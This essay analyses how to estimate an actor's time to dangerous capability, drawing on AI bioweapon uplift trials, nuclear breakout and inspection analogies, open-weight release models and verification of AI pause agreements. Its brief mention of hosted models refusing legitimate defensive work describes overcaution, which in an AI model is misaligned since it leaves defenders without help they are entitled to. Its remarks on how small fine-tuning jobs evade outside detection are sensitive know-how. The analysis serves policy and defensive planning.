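Thresholds can change in the same way as baselines. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company acknowledges that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, but finds that they do not meet the new threshold, though they might well have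 met the old one. Such a change can be justified, for instance if the old wording had come to describe nearly every model on the market. But a reader who sees only that each new model stays below the threshold would not notice that the accepted level of help had risen.

It would be sensible to publish two figures, one comparing AI's help with what misusers can get today and one comparing it with no AI at all. The first suits a decision about one release. The second suits a health ministry deciding how much to spend on defence, since an outbreak is just as severe whether the help came from one model or five. The Active Site trial belongs with the second kind. Its organisers blocked every AI tool they knew of for the internet group, including the summaries that search engines now put above their results, so it measured what AI in general added rather than the effect of any particular model.

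### People and projects outside the trials

A trial of novices estimates AI's average effect on novices, but much of the danger may come from a few unusual people. If one person in 500 could use AI to do something the others could not, a group of 77 would have an 86 percent chance of including no such person.

Even among Active Site's participants, reasoning ability made a big difference. Access to AI multiplied the odds of successfully growing cells by about 1.8. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test, roughly the gap between an average person and someone in the top sixth, had odds about 1.9 times as high. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI helped the better reasoners more than the others, but the trial was too small to rule that out.

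Trained scientists can judge advice that a novice has to take on trust, and they already have laboratory practice. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", which leaves their intentions open. A study that excludes anyone with more than two weeks of laboratory practice can't measure how much AI helps such people. They might gain less than a novice, because they need less help, or much more.

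The participants also worked alone, with email and messaging blocked. A group can divide the work, and it needs only one member who is good at each part. Suppose a project has three jobs, and each person has a 20 percent chance of managing any one of them. If the chances are independent, someone working alone completes all three 0.8 percent of the time. In a team of five where everyone tries every job, the chance that at least one person manages a given job is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, and the team completes all three about 30 percent of the time. Real chances are not independent, since a mistaken belief can mislead the whole team, but results from individuals could still badly understate what a group can do.

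The trial was also short. Its 39 sessions totaled 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, and participants had agreed not to study the subject at home. Jia and colleagues estimate that this is enough time to learn manual techniques but often not enough to become reliable at whole procedures. A determined group could continue for a year. In that time, the AI group's lead in the intermediate steps might have turned into more finished tasks, or the internet group might have caught up. On the other hand, a real group would have to find a laboratory, obtain its materials, and join the steps into one continuous project, none of which the trial required.

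Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after the last session. By then anyone could download Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored about the same as o3 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. So when the public learned how much the models of mid-2025 had helped novices, no one could withdraw models of similar general ability, and the closed developers had moved on to better ones.

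The models in the trial had their filters switched off, but nobody had trained them further for the tasks. This is one reason Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss included fine-tuning but no novices. A trial could test novices with a model fine-tuned for harm, but its organisers would have to build that model and give it to 77 strangers.

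## From help to time: estimating how close an actor is

Country scores, breakout time, network simulations, worst-case fine-tuning tests and uplift trials all concern things that nobody has done yet. They differ in whose capability they measure, what they compare it with, and whether they give the result as a length of time.

| Method | Whose capability | Compared with | Gives a time? | If a necessary input is missing | How to check it |
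|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country score | A state in a given year | Other states | No | Points for other inputs can hide the gap | See which states later succeed |
| Breakout time | A state with a known stock and known machines | A fixed amount of material, enough for one bomb | Yes, for the material only | Without centrifuges there is no finite time, but gaps in later steps make no difference | Inspectors verify the inputs, where they have access |
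| Network simulation | A state that has decided to build a weapon | The same state with other plants or under another policy | Yes, as a range | The project waits until the state gets it | Re-run finished programmes |
| Worst-case fine-tuning test | A model in the hands of a skilled team | Other open and closed models | No | The team supplies skill, data and chips, so an actor's gaps don't show | Outsiders repeat it on the published weights |
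| Uplift trial | Typical participants using a particular tool | Similar people without it | Sometimes, for the tasks in the trial | The organisers supply the equipment, so an actor's gaps don't show | Repeat it with new people |

Few states have raced for a bomb from inspected plants, so researchers have had few chances to compare a breakout estimate with the outcome. The simulation tool, however, has been tested on India, where Nurym found that it gave reasonably accurate times, according to NSSPI (2021), the nuclear security centre at Texas A&M. But the same university built the tool, and the test covered a_programme that was already in the past.

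Outsiders could repeat a worst-case fine-tuning test on any published model, but they have little to compare their results with. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

### An actor at a date, or the effect of a tool

A breakout estimate or a simulation describes one actor at one date. In *Quantifying Nuclear Weapons Latency*, Sweeney, Slanker and colleagues (2009) treated the time a state needs to build a weapon as dependent on its current technology, its resources and the priority it gives the programme.

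An uplift trial measures how much difference a tool makes to a group of people. If a tool halves the time a job takes, it could cut one group's time from four years to two and another's from six weeks to three. The trial's result is the same for both groups, but someone who needs a month to prepare a defence would run out of time only against the second.

Researchers who estimate a state's time to a weapon can also measure the effect of a single change. Johansen (2016), in *The Nuclear Weapons Latency Value of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, ran the Texas A&M tool for Iran with and without the 2015 nuclear agreement and found that the agreement considerably lengthened Iran's time to a deliverable weapon. Where Johansen did not know the capacity of an Iranian plant, he used times from Pakistan's programme.

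This method also works with an AI tool in place of the agreement. An analyst estimates how long an actor would need without the tool, changes the steps that the tool affects, and estimates again. The difference is the tool's uplift for that actor, measured in weeks or months.

### Combining the steps

Both estimates need a plan of the whole project, from the decision to go ahead to a usable result. Three rules turn the times for single steps into a total:

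- If steps follow one another, their times add up.
- If several things must all be ready before the next step can start, the slowest one sets the time.
- If there are alternative routes, the fastest one sets the time.

Project managers call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path. A step outside it has float, which the US Government Accountability Office's *Ten Best Practices* defines as how far the step can slip without delaying the end of the project. Speeding up such a step gives it more float but doesn't finish the project sooner.

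Under the second rule, uncertainty makes delay more likely than it seems. In GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, a project has to pass an electrical test and a plumbing test, each with a 60 percent chance of finishing on time. The chance that both finish on time is only 36 percent, and adding a third such test lowers it to 22 percent. One delivery milestone for a US Coast Guard ship had 57 activities leading into it. If each had a 99 percent chance of being on time, independently of the others, the chance that all were on time would still be only 56 percent.

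The third rule matters to anyone trying to slow a project down. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) models a state racing to finish its first weapons and an opponent with limited means of delaying it. The state sees each delay and changes its plan in response. In a case with three ways of enriching uranium, one task appeared in all three, and it remained a weak point however much effort the opponent could devote to causing delays. Delaying one route may only make the actor switch to another, but the actor can't avoid a step that every route shares. A tool that helps with a shared step is therefore useful whichever route the actor takes.

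### Turning a success rate into a time

Uplift trials mostly report how many people succeeded, so the success rate has to become a time before it can go into the plan. Suppose an attempt lasts d and succeeds with probability p, and a group that fails simply tries again. It always makes at least one attempt. With probability 1 − p that attempt fails and the group is back where it began, so the expected number of attempts, N, is:

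N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1 ÷ p

Each attempt lasts d, so:

expected time = d ÷ p

If an attempt takes a month and succeeds 10 percent of the time, the expected time to success is 1 ÷ 0.10, or ten months. If a tool raises the success rate to 15 percent, the expected time falls to 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7 months.

For this purpose, the ratio between the two success rates is more useful than the difference. Going from 10 to 15 percent multiplies the success rate by 1.5, which cuts the time by a third, or 3.3 months. Going from 60 to 65 percent also adds five points but saves only about four days.

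The time to success also varies widely around the average. At a 10 percent chance of success a month, 27 percent of groups would succeed within three months, while 12 percent would still be trying after twenty months. With the tool, 39 percent would succeed within three months. Someone preparing a defence should probably pay more attention to the early successes than to the average.

Now suppose the group also needs a machine that takes twelve months to arrive, and that it can make its attempts while it waits. If the attempts took exactly ten months, the project would take twelve. If the tool cut them to 6.7 months, the project would still take twelve, even though the tool worked just as well as it did in the trial.

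That result is exact only if the times are certain. If each monthly attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the group has a 28 percent chance of still having failed when the machine arrives. The expected total is therefore 14.8 months rather than 12, and the tool reduces it to about 12.9. The tool now saves nearly two months because the attempts are sometimes the bottleneck. An analyst who decides in advance which step is the bottleneck, and ignores help with every other step, would miss this saving.

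The Active Site trial may be a real example of speeding up one step without shortening the whole process. Hong and colleagues let participants try each task as often as they liked during the eight weeks. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, but the groups did not differ significantly in the time they took to complete all three core tasks. The AI group also made its first requests for materials sooner, but was about as likely as the other group to request the right ones.

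This is weak evidence of a bottleneck elsewhere, since only nine people finished the core tasks and the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The six-day difference partly reflects the larger share of AI users who succeeded at all, because Hong and colleagues compared the average time people spent without success during the trial, counting those who never succeeded as having taken until the end. Participants also worked on several tasks at once, so how long they took on one depended on how much effort they put into the others.

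Converting a trial's result into time also carries over its uncertainty. The ratio for the core tasks could have been anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the expected time by more than 60 percent or made it about four times as long.

### What the conversion assumes

The formula d ÷ p assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, so it usually overestimates the time needed by a group that learns from its failures.

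A more serious problem is that groups differ in ability. Suppose 10 percent of the groups in a one-month trial succeed. Every group may have had a 10 percent chance, in which case each would need ten months on average. Or one group in ten may have been certain to succeed within the month, while the rest would fail however long they had. A trial that gives each group one attempt can't distinguish between these cases, but letting the groups that failed try again could.

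The formula also assumes that a failed attempt only takes time. A real group might run out of money or materials, or someone might notice what it was doing. The group must also be able to tell when it has succeeded. If it trusted a lucky score, like those in Epoch AI's test of AI agents, it would stop too early.

Over a ten-month project, a group would probably get access to several better models, so using one success rate for the whole period may overstate how long the group needs. A tool may shorten each attempt as well as make it more likely to work.

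Researchers who estimate the damage from AI misuse already combine uplift with a chain of steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one such method. Researchers first estimate how often attackers with little or no AI would attempt an attack, how likely they are to succeed at each step, and how much damage they would do. Experts then judge how a model's benchmark scores should change these estimates. A computer draws many random values from the experts' ranges and combines them into a range for the overall risk.

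The output is risk rather than time, but the success rates for each step could also help estimate time to capability. The main weakness is the reliance on experts, who greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the Active Site trial.

A simple chain also treats each step as either a success or a failure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives the example of an attacker's research on a target, which arguably cannot fail but can be done well or badly. If AI improves the research, the modellers have to record the benefit as a higher chance of success in later steps. Time estimates have the same problem, because rushing one step may make the next one take longer.

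Finally, the rule about alternative routes assumes that the actor knows which route is fastest and takes it. A government might prefer a slower one, for instance because it is easier to hide. Sweeney extended the tool in *Nuclear Weapons Latency* to score routes on several criteria at once. He found that this might improve the most likely estimate in some cases, but that using it to model an adversary required many more assumptions.

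### Two ministries with the same model

An invented case shows how the rules work together. The pensions ministries of two countries, Arden and Brill, use a hosted AI model to draft replies to letters from the public. When the provider cuts them off, each ministry decides the same day to build a replacement that runs on its own machines and drafts acceptable replies to 95 percent of a test set of old letters.

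Both ministries have already downloaded the same two open-weight models. The large one needs a server full of AI chips. The small one runs on a single chip that each already has, but it is harder to bring up to the required standard.

Arden has a team that has fine-tuned models before, but no server, and buying one takes ten weeks. Brill has an idle server that it can set up in a week, but nobody who has fine-tuned a model, and hiring a team takes 26 weeks. Meanwhile, clerks in both ministries can turn old letters into training examples in four weeks.

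Each attempt to fine-tune and test a model takes two weeks. With the large model, an attempt by Arden's team has a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and one by Brill's new team has a 25 percent chance. Using the small model halves both chances. Once a model passes, security checks and installation take three more weeks.

| Step (weeks) | Arden, large model | Arden, small model | Brill, large model | Brill, small model |
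|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the hardware ready | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Get the staff ready | 0 | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| Prepare the letters | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Longest of these three | 10 | 4 | 26 | 26 |
| Fine-tune until the model passes, on average | 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Check and install | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **17** | **15** | **37** | **45** |

Arden should choose the small model and expect to take 15 weeks, while Brill should choose the large one and expect to take 37. Arden's 15 weeks is an average. It could finish in nine if the first attempt passes, and it has a one in ten chance of needing more than 23.

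Cruder measures would get this comparison wrong. A score with one point each for weights, letters, hardware and staff would give both ministries three out of four. A measure modelled on breakout time would count only the wait to get the large model running, which would put Brill ahead, at one week against the other ministry's ten.

The ministries also fit awkwardly into the four types of actor that Tse and colleagues use to judge who could misuse an open-weight model. These are ordinary users, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams able to do full fine-tuning, and well-resourced actors comparable to a model's developer. Skill and computing power broadly rise together from the first type to the last, but Arden has a professional team's skill and no server, while Brill has a server and an ordinary user's skill. An estimate for a particular actor needs to treat skill and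 computing power separately.

If both ministries get an AI coding assistant that makes each fine-tuning attempt 1.5 times as likely to pass, Arden's total falls from 15 weeks to 12.3 and Brill's from 37 to 34.3. Each saves 2.7 weeks, which is 18 percent of Arden's time but 7 percent of Brill's.

The assistant might help Brill in another way. Suppose it is good enough that the ministry's existing computer staff could do the fine-tuning after eight weeks of training, with the same 25 percent chance per attempt as the new team. Brill would no longer need to hire anyone:

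8 weeks of training + 8 weeks of fine-tuning + 3 weeks of checks = 19 weeks

This saves 18 weeks, nearly seven times as much, because the assistant now replaces the missing input instead of speeding up a later step. A trial with experienced engineers would show only the smaller effect.

A trial meant to warn of misuse therefore has to include people who lack whatever the tool might replace. Tse and colleagues recommend paying particular attention to "bottleneck capabilities", those that most directly determine whether harm is possible.

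Either ministry could check its figures by disconnecting the hosted model for a while and timing the replacement. An outsider would find the figures much harder to check. Someone who knew only that Brill owned a server and had downloaded the models might easily think it was the better prepared of the two.

### Waiting for a substitute

Arden and Brill already had suitable models. An actor without one has to wait until it can get one, perhaps because a rival developer publishes a model or somebody steals one. Commey models this wait with a yearly rate, λ, at which the actor finds an adequate substitute. Publishing a model worth q to the actor raises its expected capability t years later by q × e^(−λt), because e^(−λt) is the chance that it would otherwise still have no substitute.

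The rates for independent routes add together. This restates the rule about alternative routes, because the actor has a substitute as soon as any route produces one.

A constant rate suits events that could happen at any time, such as a leak. It suits a project with necessary steps much less well, as Commey acknowledges. Brill needs 37 weeks on average. A constant rate with that average would give it a 10 percent chance of finishing in the first four weeks and a 57 percent chance by week 31. But Brill can't finish before week 31, because it must first hire its team, pass the test and complete its checks. It has only a 25 percent chance of finishing by then, which requires passing the test at the first attempt.

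Commey adds a separate delay between a model's publication and an actor's effective use of it. The ministries' totals could serve as those delays. Suppose a developer published a suitable model today and the ministries had not already downloaded one. Half a year later, Arden would probably have a working system, but Brill would still be looking for engineers. If we treat the average delays as fixed and use Commey's starting rate for defenders, 0.70 a year, publication would by then have added 0.70q to Arden's expected capability and nothing to Brill's.

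These delays can change which policy looks best. Under Commey's starting values, publishing a model with safeguards immediately did better than giving selected defenders an early copy first, but only when defenders could put the published model to use sooner than sophisticated attackers could.

### Who gains more from publication

With the same starting values, and equal usefulness to both sides, publication helps scattered defenders more than sophisticated attackers, because the attackers are more likely to have found a substitute anyway. Commey gives a case where this is reversed. Attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, and the model is worth 1 to each. After one year, publication has added:

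attackers: e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.819

defenders: e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.223

The attackers gain about 3.7 times as much. This might describe a hosted model that hospitals and software companies can easily buy but whose provider keeps criminals out.

Even if attackers do find substitutes faster, they can still gain more from publication. In Commey's counterexample, attackers have a rate of 2 and defenders 0.5, but the model is worth 5 to the attackers and 1 to the defenders. After one year the additions are:

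attackers: 5 × e^(−2) ≈ 0.677

defenders: 1 × e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.607

The length of the period matters here too. By these figures, the attackers' advantage disappears after about 13 months, and after two years publication has added four times as much to the defenders as to the attackers. Commey's own starting values, which make the model slightly more useful to attackers (1.10) than to defenders (0.95), give a similar result. Attackers gain more over periods shorter than about seven months, and defenders gain more over longer ones. Two people who agree on every number could therefore disagree about who benefits if one is thinking of the next six months and the other of the next two years.

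Commey's numbers are illustrative, and the conclusions depend heavily on them. In one test, Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of inputs. Keeping the model under its developer's control came out best in 18 percent of the combinations, but that share fell to 8 percent when he narrowed the input ranges and rose to 32 percent when he widened them. These percentages are shares of the combinations he tried, so they don't measure how likely that policy is to be best.

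Commey's assumption that each actor finds a substitute independently of the others is also open to question. It rules out a single event that supplies everyone, such as the release of a good open-weight model, which is one of the most likely ways for a substitute to appear. Attackers and defenders could both download the model on the same day. The difference between them would then come mostly from how long each takes to put it to use, which depends on its staff and hardware.

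The model also treats a substitute as either adequate or useless. In practice, a weaker AI model may do half of a job, and an actor with enough skill may manage the rest.

### What nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that the model needs and that nobody has measured:

1. How long sophisticated actors take to get an adequate substitute by any route.
2. How long it takes different kinds of defenders to get one that they can legally use, and what it costs them.
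3. How long it takes to go from having a model to having tested protection in place.
4. How many attackers would act only because a model was public and easy to use, and how much harm they would do.
5. How much extra defence wider access produces, and how the cost of turning a capability into an attack compares with the cost of turning it into protection.
6. How often hosted providers block legitimate defensive work, how long it takes to get an exception, and whether sensitive evidence can stay on the defender's own systems.

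Existing evidence covers only small parts of this list. A model that has caught up in tests may still be months from use in a place like Brill, so an actor's time to a substitute may be longer than the release lag. The break-in at Hugging Face gave one example of hosted models refusing legitimate defensive work, which isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

Defenders could supply much of the missing data. A hospital or ministry can time a drill, record how long a software fix takes to reach its machines, and count the requests a provider refuses. The first and fourth quantities will be harder to measure, because sophisticated attackers have good reason to hide what they can do, and people who would attack only if a model became public may not yet have done anything an investigator could find.

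## Intent and warning: what outsiders can see

A country that is a year from a bomb leaves its neighbours plenty of time if they would notice the attempt within a month, and almost none if they would notice after eleven. Anyone who uses a time to capability as a warning therefore has to subtract the time that detection takes:

time left to act = time to capability − time to detection

In a 2015 Washington Institute fact sheet, Heinonen estimated how long it would take to detect and respond to a nuclear violation by Iran. He expected inspectors to notice an open violation within two weeks at worst, and the IAEA's board would then need another week or two to take formal action. If Iran tried to hide the violation, inspectors would have to rely on environmental samples from its plants. Analysing the samples would take at least two months, and following up a suspicious result would take another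 month. Heinonen thought other governments would then have only three or four months to act. A breakout time of one year, the American goal, would give them about nine months.

### How quickly inspectors have to notice

In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn different materials into the metal parts of a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the matching goals for how soon inspectors should detect that a bomb's worth of material is missing.

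| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused fuel or chemical compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural uranium, or uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The times are short because the IAEA assumes that the state has already built its workshops, practised the work and made every other part of the bomb. The times also leave out how long it takes to move the material and assemble the weapon. The IAEA can take longer to detect a diversion in a country where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

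Cochran thinks seven to ten days is realistic, since Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. The one-month goal is therefore puzzling, because a state could finish the parts before inspectors were due to notice anything. Cochran also considers a month far too short for diplomacy, and the IAEA's staff could not even finish their report in that time. If so, no inspection schedule gives useful warning about weapons-ready metal, and governments can gain time only by keeping states from stockpiling it.

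The goals are also set according to the material, without regard to the machines that could process it. In 2015 Iran could have turned its reactor-grade uranium into a bomb's worth of weapons-grade material in about three months, but the goal for reactor-grade uranium is a year. Regular visits to enrichment plants (monthly, according to Cochran's sources) reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

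By May 2024 the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) put Iran's breakout time at about one week. If inspectors came once a month on a known date, a state could start the day after they left and finish three weeks before they returned. Surprise visits help. If they happen at random, m times a month on average, the chance of at least one during a breakout lasting w months is:

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−mw)

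With one visit a month, inspectors have about a 21 percent chance of arriving in time if a breakout takes seven days, 63 percent if it takes a month, and practically 100 percent if it takes a year. To have a 90 percent chance with a one-week breakout, they would need to visit about ten times a month.

The IAEA has not been able to check Iran's most enriched uranium since June 2025. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the agency told Iran in July 2025 that this check was overdue under the one-month goal. By November 2025 the IAEA had lost "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of what the material is and where. A year later, seventeen months after the last check, it still had no access, as Liechtenstein (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*.

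Satellites have been a poor replacement for inspections. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) describes images of regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. Inspectors could not tell from the images what the vehicles were for. Iran now refuses to discuss inspections while the United States threatens further attacks, so the strikes that damaged its plants have also left outsiders with much less warning.

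### The signs an AI project leaves

No inspectorate counts model weights, and several of the signs that outsiders could use show only the largest projects.

| Sign | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model release | At least some of what the developer can do | Unreleased models, and what people do with published weights |
| Chip purchases | Who might be able to train a large model | Rented or smuggled chips, and the buyer's purpose |
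| Data-centre power and cooling | Roughly how much computing a site can do | Which jobs it is doing, and for whom |
| Cloud accounts | Who is paying, for how many chips and for how long | The purpose of the work, and the real customer if the account is in another name |
| Requests to a hosted model | What a user is trying to do | Anything the user does with a model on other machines |

A large data centre gives the longest warning. Huawei's Horinger site took about 20 months to go from land clearing to the first operating building, and anyone buying satellite images could have watched. The top of Epoch AI's range for the site's capacity is nearly four times the bottom. An estimate that rough is still precise enough to compare countries, but it does not show whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

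Small projects are much harder to see. The small fine-tuning job for Kimi K3 described earlier needs about 130 chip-hours, which a rented cluster could finish in an hour or two. The cloud company's bill for it would look like thousands of others. If the job ran on privately owned machines, the only outside record might be the download of the weights, and someone who got the weights from a friend would not leave a download record.

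Nuclear work can be small too. An analysis that Cochran quotes describes a 500-square-metre centrifuge plant that could enrich about one bomb's worth of uranium a year using less than 100 kilowatts. Sixty-four AI chips would use about as much power, assuming 1.5 kilowatts each including cooling. But the centrifuge plant would have to run for a year and would need specialised machines and a supply of uranium, so investigators would have more time and more leads than they would with the chips.

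An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute considers whether a government would know that a rival had crossed the decisive threshold of building an AI that surpasses people at every intellectual task. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior American officials still refused to believe the test had happened until they saw other intelligence. The essay argues that AI is unlikely to produce such physical evidence. It also notes that the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 and, more recently, DeepSeek's cheap models surprised American observers.

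The filters gave no advance warning, since they detected a bomb that had already exploded. The closest AI equivalent is the release of a model, which everyone can see and test. A hospital may never see a criminal group preparing, but it can see that a model able to do the group's work is now available. Defenders would therefore be safer counting their time to prepare from the release than waiting for signs of a particular attacker.

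### Misuse that has come to light

Companies that host models can watch for misuse directly. In September 2026, Anthropic was able to block the scientists mentioned earlier because their requests passed through its computers. The case is good evidence that people with relevant training sometimes make worrying requests, but it cannot show how often.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a different pattern in November 2026, in which attackers use cheap open models or buy access to other models from resellers. Attackers don't need an account with the developer to use an open model, and with resold access they use someone else's account. Commey includes access through intermediaries among the ways attackers find a substitute for a model they cannot use openly, so this part of the theory matches what attackers do.

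It also suggests that some attackers find cheap models good enough, however far they trail the best closed ones. Neither case gives a reliable count of misuse. If a company reports twice as many blocked accounts as last year, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have become better at finding it. The number could also fall while misuse rose, if attackers moved to open models.

### A pause that gives less warning each month

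Rival governments that agreed to stop improving their AI would have to catch each other cheating, and Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long they would have. The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up what the leader has already learned. Call the gap in ability G, the speed of the follower's own research a, and the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month δ. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks by a + δG a month. There is less left to copy as the follower gets closer, so diffusion slows down. At constant research speed, the follower catches up after:

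catch-up time = (1 ÷ δ) × ln(1 + δG ÷ a)

A follower six months behind therefore needs more than six months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan uses 12 months, based on a judgement by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The model produces that figure only if diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start.

During the pause, neither country improves its models, so the gap stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that, because of diminishing returns, research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating two years into the pause has four times the research capacity it had at the beginning, so it catches up sooner.

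| Month in which cheating starts | Catch-up time | Detections per month needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 |

The last column comes from comparing what a country gains by complying and by cheating. In Gan's example, mutual compliance is worth 2.5 to each country and successful cheating is worth 3.2. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, and the resulting race is worth only 1.0. With P as the chance of timely detection, cheating does not pay if:

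(1 − P) × 3.2 + P × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

This gives P ≥ 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 percent. Detections occur at random, as surprise visits did in the Iranian example, so the required number of detections per month is 0.383 divided by the catch-up time in months.

The gain from an agreement also has to cover the cost of monitoring. Each country's payoff is 1.5 higher under an agreement than in a race, and at Gan's assumed cost, that gain covers at most 0.056 detections a month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.056 gives a minimum catch-up time of about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this minimum after 18.9 months, and from then on at least one country would do better to refuse the agreement.

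The date moves a lot with the inputs:

- If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, it cannot start.
- If each side also commits to the same amount of safety research and can verify it, the date moves to month 25.5.
- If a country needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a breach, the date falls to month 10.9. It also falls to month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months.
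- A follower with as much computing power as the leader, and no help from diffusion, would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start. At the baseline cost, no agreement would work.

Gan says the values are illustrative, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The standard for deterrence is also low. A 32 percent chance of detection may make cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would escape detection 68 percent of the time. A government that feared a catastrophe would probably want a much higher chance of detection.

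In the model, being overtaken during the pause also counts as a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, however, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first after restarting on schedule. The deadline therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable, perhaps because a country could use it to attack. When Gan replaces the game's mild risks of catastrophe with the much higher ones in the underlying scenario, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would not restart even if it caught the follower cheating.

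The basic mechanism depends less on these choices. As long as chips accumulate, a secret project that starts later runs faster, so a fixed deadline for detection will eventually be too long. Outsiders can't detect this speedup from the visible gap between two countries' models. If cheating must be detected and answered within a year, and a breach that starts in month 12 is detected ten months later, the rule is met but the follower has already caught up. Inspectors in Iran had a similar problem when breakout time fell to a week while their detection goal stayed at a month.

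### Whether being close deters or provokes

Detecting a capability does not show what someone intends to do with it. When the IAEA plans its inspections, it identifies every plausible technical path by which a state could get enough material for a bomb, and deliberately makes no judgement about whether the state intends to follow one. This is prudent for inspectors, but a government deciding how to react needs some view of intent, because most countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants have never built a bomb.

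Fuhrmann argued in 2025 that a country can get some of the benefits of nuclear deterrence just by being able to build a weapon. *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann, 2026) gives three conditions for success. The country must be able to make fissile material, it must convince others that it is not bent on arming, and the stakes must be high enough to make its threat believable. Fuhrmann considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan the best placed. His earlier work with Tkach found fewer military disputes against countries with plants that can make fissile material, which gives the argument some statistical support.

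The opposing view is that a country close to building a bomb gives its enemies a reason to attack before it finishes. Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, although American intelligence agencies judged that Iran's leader had not ordered a weapon. A country's threat to build a bomb if attacked is also weak when the attack can destroy its means of building one.

Iran did not meet Fuhrmann's second condition, because it had failed to reassure anyone. This judgment does not depend on hindsight. On June 12, 2025, the day before Israel's first strikes, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement and that inspectors could not verify that all its nuclear material was accounted for. Iran is therefore a poor test of what latency does for a country that others trust.

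Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are also weak evidence on whether the ability to build a bomb deters attack, because all three are American allies and an enemy would have reason to hesitate anyway. The most defensible reading is that the same capability can deter or provoke, depending on whether others trust its owner and whether they could destroy it. A government's fallback AI models might be harder to destroy than Iran's capability, since bombing a data centre would destroy the chips there but not copies of the weights held elsewhere.

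Very little of this applies to small groups. A capability deters others only if they know about it, and a criminal group that advertised one would attract the police. Such a group also couldn't easily reassure people by inviting inspectors in. A group that wants to cause harm gains most by keeping quiet until it acts.

Investigators cannot calculate what share of the groups able to misuse an open-weight model turn out to be dangerous, because they learn mainly about groups that acted or got caught. Nobody can list the capable groups that did not misuse one. Fuhrmann and Tkach had a fuller record for nuclear weapons and could list 31 countries with the relevant nuclear plants, 10 of which built bombs.

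That share is probably tiny, which makes warning signs much less useful. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, ten of whom plan serious harm, and a pattern of use appears in 90 percent of the dangerous customers and 1 percent of the others. The company would flag nine dangerous customers and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be right. An equally accurate sign for the 31 countries would flag nine of the ten that built bombs and usually none of the rest. A sign good enough to justify sending inspectors to a country may therefore be far too weak to justify closing a customer's account.

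### Giving defenders a head start

Even if nobody can reliably spot a dangerous small group in time, a developer can give defenders more time by giving them a model first. In what Commey calls a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model immediately and the public gets it at a later date, τ. The window gives defenders a head start only if they have protection in place before the public release and before attackers find an adequate substitute.

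Let μ be the yearly rate at which defenders finish deploying protection and λ the yearly rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute. The first of these two events is the defenders' with probability μ ÷ (μ + λ), and it happens before the public release with probability 1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ). Multiplying them gives:

chance of a head start = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey gives a case in which the window is a year long but nearly worthless. Defenders have a rate of 0.5, so they take two years on average, and attackers have a rate of 4, so they take three months. The chance of a head start is:

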